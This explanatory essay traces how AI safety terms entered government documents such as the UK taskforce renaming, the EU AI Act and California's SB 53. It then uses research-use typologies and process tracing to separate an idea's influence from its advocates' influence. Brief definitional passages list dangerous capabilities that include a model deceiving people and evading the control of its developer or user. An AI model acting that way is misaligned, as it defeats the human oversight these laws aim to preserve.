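# How AI safety concepts entered official policy documents, and how to tell an idea's influence from its advocates' influence

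## Four safety terms and the official documents they entered

Since 2023, governments have adopted much of the vocabulary of researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). "Frontier model", "dangerous capability", "compute threshold" and "systemic risk" now appear in statutes, executive orders, summit declarations and statements to parliaments. "Systemic risk" was already used in finance, while the other three came into policy mainly from AI research. It is fairly easy to show that a term has moved from a paper into an official document, but much harder to show that the idea behind it changed what a government did, as a small British episode illustrates.

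In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a £100 million expert taskforce on AI (UKTN, *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands*, 2023). In June the government named Ian Hogarth as its chair (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, 2023). In July *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 researchers (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), defined "frontier AI" as highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. On 7 September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its first progress report attributed the change to "these potentially significant frontier risks" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Twelve days later, ministers said the new name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence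 Policy Update*, 2023). Some of the official wording around the change closely follows the paper's, and the progress report also announced that Divya Siddarth, who co-wrote the paper, would join the taskforce on secondment.

The paper may have changed the government's mind. Officials may have read it, or heard its argument from someone who had, and come to believe that the most capable models pose a distinct danger that needs its own team. The new name would then have followed from that belief.

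Officials may instead have been lobbied. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and others at research institutes that wanted governments to act, though the paper carries a notice that authorship implies no endorsement by anyone's employer. The taskforce was counting on Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI for deep access to their models, and it was recruiting from the small field of AI safety research. Officials in that position might accept a term because people they depended on kept pressing for it, whatever they thought of the theory.

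Officials may instead have adopted "frontier" because it was a useful label. By September the government's AI safety summit was eight weeks away, and its taskforce was named after a type of technology, with no reference to safety. "Frontier" was already in use and sounded ambitious. If so, the same people would have done the same work under another name had the paper never appeared.

The dates and the wording fit all three accounts equally well, since each would lead us to expect a paper in July and matching words in September. Different officials may also have had different reasons. Yet funders, critics and historians all draw conclusions from matches like this one. A foundation that pays for policy research can count the renaming as a return on its grants. A critic of the AI companies can cite it as evidence that industry told the government what to say, and a historian can cite it as the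 moment when an idea began to influence government. At most one of them has the main cause right. If officials adopted the term without changing their beliefs, a funder who thinks they were persuaded could pay for more papers even though the earlier ones had no effect.

### The terms

A **foundation model** is a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots are familiar examples. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is not a foundation model because it does only one kind of task.

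A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 summit, used roughly that definition, describing models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Anderljung and colleagues added a second condition, that the model could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks. They avoided the phrase "general-purpose AI" because European legislators were already using it. In EU law, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, even if it is well behind the frontier.

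A **dangerous capability** is something a model can do that could cause severe harm. The paper's examples include enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control by deception. The term refers to what the model is able to do, which may differ from what it does for an ordinary user. President Joe Biden's administration wrote a similar list into *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, and specified that a model met the definition even if the developer had added safeguards to block the harmful use.

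**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single calculation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. According to the British discussion paper, training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million over the preceding decade.

The unit is confusing because engineers also measure hardware speed in floating-point operations *per second*. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS describes the training thresholds in US bills as operations per second, when they are totals. Biden's order used a total of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) for a model and a speed of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the total for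 a model.

A **compute threshold** is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Regulators use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do because developers can estimate compute before training, while nobody can reliably predict capabilities that early. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a very large amount of compute as an initial way to identify possible frontier models, and warned that better data and algorithms could produce equally capable models with less compute.

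In finance, **systemic risk** is the risk that one failure spreads through the whole system. The EU's AI Act uses the term differently, for what the European Commission describes as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, extends to harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread "at scale across the value chain".

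The four terms overlap more than their separate histories suggest. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act puts a model in the "systemic risk" class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. The European term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and the Californian term "frontier model" therefore cover largely the same models, though the European compute threshold is ten times lower and so covers more of them.

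### The official texts, by date

Five documents come up repeatedly in the history of these terms.

- **30 October 2023, Executive Order 14110 (United States).** Biden directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", his administration's name for broadly trained models that could seriously endanger security or public health. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the US Code.
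- **1 November 2023, Bletchley Declaration.** On the opening day of Britain's AI Safety Summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint text on AI risk. The United States and China were both among them, as James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*.
- **21 May 2024, Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul).** Sixteen companies, from OpenAI and Google to China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
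- **13 June 2024, AI Act (European Union).** This is the date on the regulation itself, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reproduces in an archive of AI laws and policies. It entered into force that August. Makers of the most advanced models have had duties under it since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as the European Commission set out in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.
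- **29 September 2025, Senate Bill 53, or SB 53 (California).** Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, by the account of the Future of Privacy Forum in *California’s SB 53*.

### What a word does in each kind of text

The term "frontier model" determines which developers California's SB 53 covers. The act's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer whose largest model is below that threshold has no obligations under the act. A developer that exceeds it must publish a transparency report with each new model. If the developer also has revenues above $500 million a year, it must publish and follow a safety framework or risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fines are higher in Europe. Under the European Commission's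 *Article 101*, makers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

Lawmakers also lose some control over a word once they have enacted it. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of 69 terms for advanced AI, courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may interpret "frontier AI" in a sense that no researcher intended. A poorly chosen definition can also become outdated. The survey cites the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed of 195 million operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

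An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government. It can impose duties on companies where an existing law allows, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for his reporting requirement. His 10^26 figure applied only until the Commerce Secretary set better technical conditions. The next president was able to cancel the whole order without a vote in Congress. Executive orders also differ in how strictly their terms bind companies. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, has its own term, "covered frontier model", which officials are to define by a model's cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But the arrangement the order sets up for developers is voluntary, according to its text in the Federal Register.

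*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, has no enforcement mechanism. Its signatories "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and they promise to act "as appropriate". The wording is evidence of what all 29 delegations could accept, which may differ from what any one of them believed. For instance, the description of the "frontier" includes some narrow AI systems as well as general-purpose models.

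The Seoul document differs again because companies made the promises in it, though two governments announced them. AGORA's text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls them "voluntary commitments", but some are more demanding than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

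Discussion papers need particular care because they look official but don't commit anyone to a policy. The British paper on frontier AI is on the government's website under the government's name, but it carries a notice near the top that it "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government). Someone searching official documents for "frontier AI" would find the term dozens of times in this paper but learn little about what ministers had decided.

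A speech puts the speaker's reputation behind a policy, often before an official document sets it out. Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that the taskforce would become an AI Safety Institute. The document describing what the institute would do came a week later, the same day that the responsible minister, Donelan (2023), wrote to a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. Anyone dating an idea's arrival has to choose between the speech and the document.

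The renaming of the taskforce belongs at the weak end of this range. It created no duty and took almost no effort, which is one reason the useful-label reading is hard to dismiss. Words have more force in statutes, but it would be a mistake to look only there, because companies have much more reason to fight over a term that carries fines than over one in a summit declaration. CSIS traces one safety idea, compulsory testing of models by outside experts, in two American states. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. In New York, it was in the first draft of a similar law, the RAISE Act, but met fierce opposition and was removed before the governor signed the bill. The terms that survive in binding law have been through that kind of bargaining, so it is hardest to separate an idea from the pressure around it where words have the most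 force.

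## What it means for a government to adopt an idea

"Adopting an idea" can mean anything from copying a phrase into a press release to changing what a cabinet believes. People who disagree about whether AI safety researchers influenced a government may just have different levels of adoption in mind. The table lists five levels at which a government can take up an idea, with a rough check for each.

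| Level | What has happened | A rough check |
|---|---|---|
| Word | The term appears in an official text | Search for the term |
| Definition | Officials use the source's account of what the term covers | Compare the two definitions condition by condition |
| Frame | The idea settles what the document treats as the danger, who causes it and what would help | Strike out the idea and see whether the document's plan still makes sense |
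| Rule | Someone's duties depend on the concept | Change the definition and see whether anyone's duties change |
| Belief | Officials sincerely hold the idea and reason with it | No single text can settle this |

A government can adopt only part of a definition, as when the British discussion paper left out Anderljung and colleagues' condition that a frontier model could be dangerous. A definition can also have more legal effect in one text than in another. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* separates definitions that clarify what lawmakers intend from those that give people rights or obligations, and only the second kind reaches the level of a rule.

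Frames are easiest to see when they conflict. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large models to safeguard against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The bill treated the model as the source of danger and made its developer responsible, while Newsom's objection attributed much of the danger to how people use a model. A document could discuss "frontier models" at length within either frame.

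The belief level needs the most care. The political scientist Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, defines an ideational theory as one in which a "cognitive structure" explains how the people who hold it respond to a choice. This structure is a general mental picture of some part of the world, which can be a claim about how things are or about what matters. He requires that decision-makers hold it sincerely, which excludes arguments they produce afterwards to justify themselves. Analogies, metaphors and images can also count. "Frontier" is a metaphor, so an official could hold the idea as a picture of a moving edge with unknown dangers beyond it, without ever having read a definition.

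A government can reach a "high" level of adoption without having passed through the lower ones, so the levels do not form a ladder with belief at the top. Ladders of research use have the same problem. Knott and Wildavsky proposed one in 1980, with seven steps that end in implementation and impact. *Knowledge in process*, a study of health research and local policy, compares it with the other common ways of classifying research use and finds that symbolic use, where officials cite research to justify themselves, does not seem to fit on any step.

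### How the levels come apart

The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park was still using the word "frontier" when it reached New Delhi in February 2026, but the word had lost most of its safety content. At Seoul in 2024, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI, including help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Two voluntary promises announced in New Delhi are called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One is to gather evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, and the other is to improve the evaluation of AI in under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Both may well be worth doing, but neither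 is about catastrophic harm. Singh et al., in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, describe the series as having moved from the existential risks of frontier AI to AI's real-world impact.

A government can also adopt an idea under another name. California's SB 53 doesn't define "dangerous capability", but its definition of "catastrophic risk" covers much of the same concept. In AGORA's copy of the act, this is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Help with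 weapons and evading control were both on Anderljung and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities. The EU similarly uses "systemic risk", a term borrowed from finance.

Showing that a government adopted a rule without believing the idea behind it is harder, because the evidence about belief is usually poor. Newsom's veto message criticised regulating by cost and number of computations. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses a number of computations to determine who is covered.

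He may have changed his mind. The Governor's report on frontier AI policy had come out by then, and the legislature cited it in the act. But he could also have signed without changing his mind. In the act's findings, the legislature concedes his earlier point that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The act also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year and consider how simple the test is, how soon developers can apply it and whether outsiders can verify it. Someone could accept a compute threshold for those reasons and still think that compute is a poor measure of danger.

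The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe the stated reason for the veto. He thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that also covered smaller models. If thezvi is right, the veto message is little evidence of what Newsom thought about thresholds even in 2024, so we can only guess at his belief, although we know exactly what the rule is.

The case is clearer further down the hierarchy. Staff at California's Office of Emergency Services have to run a system for reporting critical safety incidents, whether or not they take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) describes something similar called "imposed use", where a mandate requires people to act on research. It also describes people using research unknowingly, as when a school district adopts a curriculum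 without being aware of the studies behind it.

Finally, policymakers can believe an idea that never becomes a rule. Jacobs gives two reasons. A decision may need several people to agree, and those who hold the idea may be outvoted. Politicians also take public positions that differ from what they think when it suits them. A minister could be fully convinced that frontier models are dangerous, lose the argument in cabinet and then defend the opposite policy in parliament.

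### Three uses of research, and Weiss's seven

Scholars of evaluation and public administration have studied a similar problem since the 1970s: what it means for an official to "use" research. They usually distinguish instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. Many later writers credit this typology to Carol Weiss, who studied the use of social research in the US government. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*, for instance, credits Weiss with starting the typology and Pelz with expanding it. Alkin and King (2016) spread the credit more widely in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*. According to their account, in 1977 Robert Rich separated instrumental from conceptual use, Weiss developed the conceptual kind under the name "enlightenment", and Karin Knorr added symbolic use. Weiss's 1979 paper, the one people usually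 cite, has seven categories.

Officials use research instrumentally when they apply it directly to a decision. Rich counted only cases where officials could document how they had applied it. A regulator uses a paper instrumentally if she sets a compute threshold because the paper persuaded her that the threshold would cover the right models. Her use reaches the levels of both rule and belief.

Conceptual use changes how officials think about an issue without leading to any particular action. It belongs at the levels of frame and belief, and it may not appear in any text. Weiss thought it was the more common kind of use. *Carrie Conaway recommends "Research for policy's sake"* quotes Weiss's observation that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems".

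In symbolic use, officials cite research to support a decision they reached on some other basis, or an opinion they already held. An idea used this way would probably appear at the level of the word, often with a definition and sometimes with a rule. Knorr also described a second form, in which an official announces an evaluation to signal that something is being done while postponing the action itself.

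The uses don't correspond exactly to the levels, because the typology sorts research by what officials do with it, while the levels describe how far an idea has got. An official may sincerely believe an idea and still use it as a hook, if the belief played no part in the decision. The boundaries between the uses are also blurred, as Pelz pointed out in 1978 in a passage that Alkin and King reproduce. If evidence persuades an official to choose one option over another, the use is instrumental. If it strengthens the official's belief in a choice already made, the use is conceptual. If the official then shows it to a legislative committee, the use is symbolic. A British minister who read *Frontier AI Regulation* in the summer of 2023 could have used it in all three ways within a week.

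Some categories in Weiss's longer list suit AI policy better than the familiar three. In her tactical model, according to AcaWiki's summary of *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, an agency benefits from research whatever the findings are. It can use the research to deflect criticism, gain prestige from well-known researchers, or build up a group of academics who will defend its budget. A new AI body that recruits eminent scientists may want their ideas, their reputations or both. In her political model, officials have already taken sides and use research to support their side. Weiss thought research could still be useful in this case. She argued that findings are more likely to affect the outcome when they have partisans ready to fight for them.

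She was also less optimistic about enlightenment than the name suggests. Ideas that spread gradually through the informed public aren't checked for accuracy, so wrong generalisations can spread along with sound ones. Proof that an idea has changed how a government thinks is therefore no evidence that the idea is true.

### Adoption, the idea's effect and the advocates' effect

Writers on influence often treat three claims as one: that a government adopted an idea, that the idea changed a decision, and that the idea's advocates changed the decision. Testing each claim requires a different comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

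A government has adopted an idea only if its officials would have written or reasoned differently had nobody put it forward.

When an idea has organised advocates, comparing a decision with what would have been decided without the idea can't separate its influence from theirs. Without the idea there would have been no campaign for it, so any difference in the decision could be due to the absence of either. The William T. Grant Foundation suggests roughly this comparison when it proposes asking whether research altered what would have occurred without it.

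We can isolate the idea's influence by imagining that the same people, with the same money, jobs and access to ministers, had pressed a different idea. To isolate the advocates' influence, we can instead imagine that the papers had appeared in the same places, but nobody had briefed officials about them, funded fellowships or drafted amendments.

| Same idea, no campaign | Same campaign, another idea | Reading |
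|---|---|---|
| Decision stays the same | Decision changes | The idea mattered and the campaign was unnecessary |
| Decision changes | Decision stays the same | The campaign mattered and another idea would have served |
| Decision changes | Decision changes | The decision needed both |
| Decision stays the same | Decision stays the same | Either would have been enough, or neither mattered |

The "no idea" comparison is useful again for the last row. If removing both the idea and the campaign would have changed the decision, either one alone would have been enough. If the decision would have stayed the same even then, officials had other reasons for it, and the idea at most gave them a way to present it.

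Weiss's political model suggests that the third row may be common, since ideas do better with partisans and partisans need something to argue for. The William T. Grant Foundation says that policymakers often get their research from interest groups, who distil it to support their own positions. An official may therefore encounter the idea and the campaign for it in the same meeting. If a decision needed both, the credit can't be divided between them, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

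The answer also depends on which decision is being explained. Sunak announced Britain's taskforce before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, so the paper cannot have caused the announcement, though its ideas may already have been circulating. The taskforce's change of name in September is also a poor test, because a campaign for another idea would hardly have produced the word "frontier". A better question is why the taskforce concentrated on severe risks from the most capable models. Suppose the same researchers had pressed equally hard for tests of bias in hiring software. If the taskforce would then have spent its money on bias, the content of the idea made little difference to officials, who were following whoever had their attention.

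### Three hard cases

**An idea that officials would have reached alone.** By 2023 anyone could see that chatbots were improving quickly, and an official with no contact with AI safety researchers might have concluded that the newest models needed special attention. Jacobs explains that such cases are common because a change in the world that makes an idea more credible often changes people's incentives in the same direction. In his example, the Soviet Union's more cooperative foreign policy under Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s may have come from "new thinking" about security, or from a weak economy and a Western arms build-up. Those pressures may also have helped to bring the new thinkers to power.

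If British officials did reach the idea on their own, they believed it and it may have changed what they did, but the researchers deserve no credit for the decision. So an idea's influence is separate from its authors' influence even when nobody campaigns for it. The comparison also has to account for timing. If a paper led officials to the idea in 2023, it influenced them even if they would have reached it by themselves in 2025.

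**An official who was once an advocate.** When an advocate takes a government post, at least one official holds the idea, as when Divya Siddarth, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, was seconded to the taskforce. But adoption at the belief level depends on what the people with authority over the decision in question believe. The government's belief may also have led to the appointment. Jacobs notes that people who delegate a task tend to choose someone who shares their goals, so a minister who is already worried about frontier models will appoint people who worry about them too. Finding out whether the appointment mattered requires comparing it with the appointment of an equally able person who did not hold the idea.

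Such an official is still an advocate when persuading colleagues to accept the idea, just as they were outside government. But a decision they make within their own authority, because they believe the idea, counts as the idea's influence.

A legislator can adopt a concept in order to weaken it. Suppose a legislator who opposes any AI regulation sees that some bill will pass, and votes for a definition of "frontier model" so narrow that it covers hardly any company. The law now contains the term, a definition and a rule, but the legislator doesn't believe in the rule's purpose. Advocates have changed the decision, because there would have been no bill to weaken without their pressure, but they got much less than the text suggests. Weiss would probably have called this tactical. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security applies more strongly here than it did to SB 1047, since such a law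 might satisfy the public without reducing the danger.

However, a sincere drafter could write the same clause. SB 53's findings state an intention to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which is a respectable reason for a narrow definition. The final text will rarely reveal which motive the drafter had, so earlier drafts and records of who asked for which change are more useful.

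### Can ideas be separated from interests?

All of this assumes that we can distinguish acting on an idea from acting on an interest, such as winning votes or keeping companies friendly. The political scientist Blyth (2003), in *Structures Do Not Come with an Instruction Sheet*, disputes that interests are ready-made explanations. As the title suggests, Blyth argues that people cannot tell from their circumstances alone what to want or how to get it, so they need ideas to work out what their interests are. Jacobs cites Blyth for the view that ideas and interests cannot be separated at all, and Campbell (2002), reviewing research on ideas and policy, reports that several scholars had come to think that ideas affect how people define their interests.

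Even if Sunak's government took up frontier safety out of self-interest, because leading the world on it would bring prestige, that interest depended on ideas. The government had to believe already that frontier AI was a distinct subject, that other countries would come to care about it and that Britain could lead. Jacobs himself gives another example. A politician who wants only to be re-elected could court the median voter or the party's loyal supporters, and political scientists disagree about which works better. We can therefore predict very little from a politician's desire for votes until we know what he believes about voters.

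Jacobs replies mainly by assuming that ideas can be described independently of interests, of the people who hold them and of the outcomes they explain. He reasons that otherwise nobody could ask whether ideas have an effect of their own. This explains why a researcher needs the assumption, but it does not show that it is true.

A more modest reply seems stronger, which is that we can ask whether one particular idea changed one particular decision without separating ideas from interests in general. We hold the official's other beliefs fixed, including beliefs about votes and prestige, and ask what would have happened without this one. Two ministers in similar posts, facing similar pressures, might disagree about whether frontier models are a distinct danger. If they also choose differently, Blyth's argument gives no reason to deny that the difference in belief explains it. The campaign is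 also easier to identify than an interest, because it consists of things people did, such as meetings, grants and appointments.

Blyth's objection rules out concluding that a decision was mostly due to ideas or mostly due to interests, as if these were separate causes. It also leaves a hard case for the table of comparisons. Advocates may succeed by persuading a minister that an issue is good politics, without persuading her that the danger is real. A sincere new belief has then changed her decision, but that belief is about her own political prospects, and the safety idea was only the occasion for it.

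## Ideational process tracing and the tests it applies

Nobody can rerun 2023 to make the comparisons that define influence, so an investigator has to look for evidence of it in what happened. One way to do this is process tracing, which tests a causal explanation by searching a single case for the evidence that each step should have left.

Psychologists coined the term "process tracing" around 1970 for techniques that examine the intermediate steps in people's reasoning, and the political scientist Alexander George borrowed it for historical cases in 1979. Bennett and Checkel (2012) tell this history in *Process Tracing* and explain the method with a row of fifty dominoes lying on a table. The first domino may have toppled the rest, the wind may have blown them over, or somebody may have bumped the table. Any of these could explain the fallen row, so we need evidence about what happened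 in between, such as whether anyone heard the dominoes fall in succession and how each one is lying.

Jacobs adapted the method to ideas in the 2011 working paper and revised the advice in a later book chapter, *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*.

### Four kinds of test

Process tracers sort evidence by how much it can help settle a question, using a classification by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The classification is easiest to follow with examples from criminal cases.

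| Test | Example | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A dead racehorse trainer was carrying a bill for a costly dress, which suggests that he needed money | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | The suspect was in the state on the day of the murder | Still credible, but unproven | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | The suspect was holding a smoking gun just after the murder | Strongly supported | Still possible |
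| Doubly decisive | The bank's camera filmed the face of every robber | Confirmed, with its rivals eliminated | Eliminated |

The dress bill comes from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) uses to teach the method. Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, because the same clue can fall into different ones depending on what the investigator assumes. The strength of a test also depends on how often the evidence would turn up even if the hypothesis were false. Being in the state means little if the suspect lives there, and Bennett and Checkel point out that a smoking gun is less damning at a crowded shooting range.

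Counting items of evidence is therefore a poor way to choose between explanations, because a document we would expect under only one explanation is stronger evidence than a dozen that fit them all. Jacobs cautions that none of the 2011 strategies can supply a smoking gun by itself, though several work as hoop tests.

### What counts as an ideational explanation

Jacobs's 2011 definition is too broad on its own, because almost every account of a decision involves somebody's sincere beliefs. The chapter therefore adds the condition that the belief must not be simply a product of the material circumstances of the choice.

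Suppose two governments set different tariffs because they disagree about what tariffs do. If tariffs work differently in the two economies, and each government has noticed, circumstances explain the different tariffs. If tariffs work the same way in both, and the officials disagree because they trained at different universities, the explanation is ideational.

An investigator therefore has to show that the decision-makers held the idea, that they applied it to this decision, and that it came from somewhere other than the situation they faced. The last of these is hard to show for AI because the situation was changing quickly. An official who came to fear the newest models purely by watching what they could do would hold a sincere belief, but it would not count as an ideational cause under the tests in Jacobs's chapter.

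### Why ideas are hard to test

There are many rival explanations. A politician may be pursuing the general good, the good of one industry, promotion or personal income, and each aim can justify several policies. If an investigator suspects that two governments spent different amounts because they held different economic theories, a critic may answer that unemployment was higher in one country. If unemployment was the same in both, the critic can point instead to inflation, voters' expectations for the coming year, or the demands of the governing party's core supporters. An investigator with only a few governments to compare cannot hold all of these factors constant.

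People's ideas also tend to favor the same choices as their interests. Conservative districts usually elect members of Congress who are sincerely conservative and who would risk their seats by voting otherwise, so either their beliefs or their interest in reelection could explain their votes.

Public statements make ideas look more powerful than they are. Politicians have good reason to present a self-interested decision as sound policy, and arguments for sound policy usually rest on some respectable theory. They have the same reason to do this in memoirs and interviews years later. Even honest witnesses can mislead, because people find it uncomfortable to act against their beliefs and often change the beliefs as a result. A minister who first defended a policy to win votes may come to believe in it, and would then truthfully report a belief that she did not hold when she made the decision.

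Statistical comparisons err in the other direction, by understating the influence of ideas. Economists can measure unemployment far more precisely than anyone can measure what a finance minister thinks, and random error in measuring a cause makes its effect look smaller.

The most important step, in which a belief influences a decision, happens inside somebody's head, so it is harder to observe than lobbyists' letters or bargaining between parties. Even when we know that a minister held a belief, we still have to show that it influenced her decision.

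### What officials say in private

Jacobs begins with cabinet minutes, letters between officials and other records of private discussion, because people who are trying to reach a good decision together have less reason to pose. Yuen Foong Khong used such records to study American decisions in the Vietnam War, and found that senior officials repeatedly judged military options by analogy with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and with the Korean War. Khong also made a riskier prediction, that officials attached to an analogy would discount information that did not fit it and read ambiguous information in its favour. The records supported this prediction. Such a consistent pattern of bias is much harder to fake than an analogy that a speechwriter adds for show.

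The arguments officials leave out can be just as informative. The people who designed the world's first public pension, in Germany in 1889, thought of it as insurance and discussed its finances as an insurer would. They never discussed whether a later government might raid the accumulated fund, though political misuse wiped it out within 30 years. Even participants whose case this risk would have helped did not raise it, which is hard to explain if everyone was simply choosing arguments to win.

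That inference depends on having nearly complete transcripts from several bodies. If the archive is patchy, silence may only mean that the relevant page is missing. A belief that everybody shares may also go unspoken because nobody needs to argue for it. Ministers also argue tactically in private, since they have to persuade each other as well as the public. Jacobsen (1995), in *Much Ado About Ideas*, quotes Daniel Ellsberg's recollection that when he was an official in Washington, people often discussed some considerations but "almost never" wrote them down, for fear of leaks. If the unwritten considerations were mostly the embarrassing ones, even a secret archive will make ideas look more important than they were.

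### Decisions and disagreements over time

If a belief shapes policy, it should outlast the circumstances that favour it. Judith Goldstein studied more than a century of American trade policy, including decades when protectionism was the dominant idea and later decades when free trade was. After the Second World War, Congress and successive presidents kept cutting tariffs even as the country's trade position got much worse and well-organised interests lobbied hard for protection. If economic conditions or lobbying had been driving policy, we would expect it to have changed course. This case is unusually helpful for separating ideas from advocacy because the lobbying opposed the dominant idea.

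Consistency over time is weak evidence of an idea's influence if circumstances hardly changed. Some believers should also be expected to change their minds. Sheri Berman treats an idea as a filter on incoming information, so the stubbornness of the German Social Democrats is evidence for her account of them. In the Weimar years they refused to seek support beyond the working class despite strong electoral reasons to do so. Peter Hall allows for learning. He found that British policymakers stuck to Keynesian economics through years of poor results in the 1970s, then abandoned it after high inflation and high unemployment occurred together, which the theory could not explain.

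An investigator has to choose between these views in advance, because otherwise both persistence and change would count as support. A regulator who gave up a compute threshold after a small model proved dangerous might never have believed in it, or might have believed in it and changed her mind because of the new evidence.

The order of steps within one decision can also distinguish between motives. In 1925 British ministers set up a pay-as-you-go state pension, in which each year's taxes covered that year's pensions, rather than building up a fund in advance. Electoral interest and belief both favoured this choice. It was easier to sell to voters because it cost less at first and paid more generous pensions sooner, and it suited an old belief in Whitehall that politicians could not be trusted to leave a large fund alone.

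Jacobs separates the two explanations by asking who removed the other option, and when. Conservative ministers, who had elections to win, first designed a scheme with a full fund. They sent it to a committee of unelected civil servants, who rejected it because they believed politicians would spend the money. There is no sign that anyone in government considered the fund again. This sequence fits an explanation based on that belief much better than one based on votes. But officials often anticipate what their superiors want, and the committee might have rejected a plan it expected ministers to drop. Ministers might also have sent the plan to the committee to have it rejected. Jacobs thinks both unlikely because ministers had designed the scheme themselves.

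The chapter also compares people inside the same government. Andrew Bennett, studying Soviet and Russian military interventions, found that veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan were among the strongest military opponents of the later war in Chechnya. The army as a whole stood to gain resources and influence from a new war, but only some of its members had experienced the earlier failure. Jacobs considers the test nearly doubly decisive when exposure to an idea and material interest are spread differently among the participants, provided we can measure what people sincerely wanted.

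### How the idea reached the people who decided

An idea that shaped a decision should normally have a source that predates the decision and is independent of it. Goldstein traces postwar free-trade policy to work done in American economics departments decades earlier. Jacobs treats this requirement as a hoop test against the suspicion that officials used the idea to justify a decision they took for other reasons. Passing the test does not remove the suspicion, because officials can look through existing ideas and pick whichever suits them. The test can also reject a true explanation if the idea was a minister's own and she had never expressed it before.

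The idea must then have reached the people who made the decision. Most American economists had accepted free trade by the end of the nineteenth century, but the idea had almost no effect on policy because economists had little contact with officials and Congress had no interest in their models. Free-trade arguments spread only after universities began teaching economics to large numbers of students, some of whom later popularised the arguments. Goldstein's account is persuasive because free-trade policy appeared only after the idea had a path to policymakers.

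Alastair Iain Johnston looked for a similar path in China's shift towards cooperation on arms control, and found one. Many Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes or taken part in meetings and training with American organisations committed to arms control, and much of this happened before the policy changed. Johnston treated this evidence as a hoop test. His caution was sensible, because he later concluded from the content of the agreements China was willing to join that the new ideas had not caused the change.

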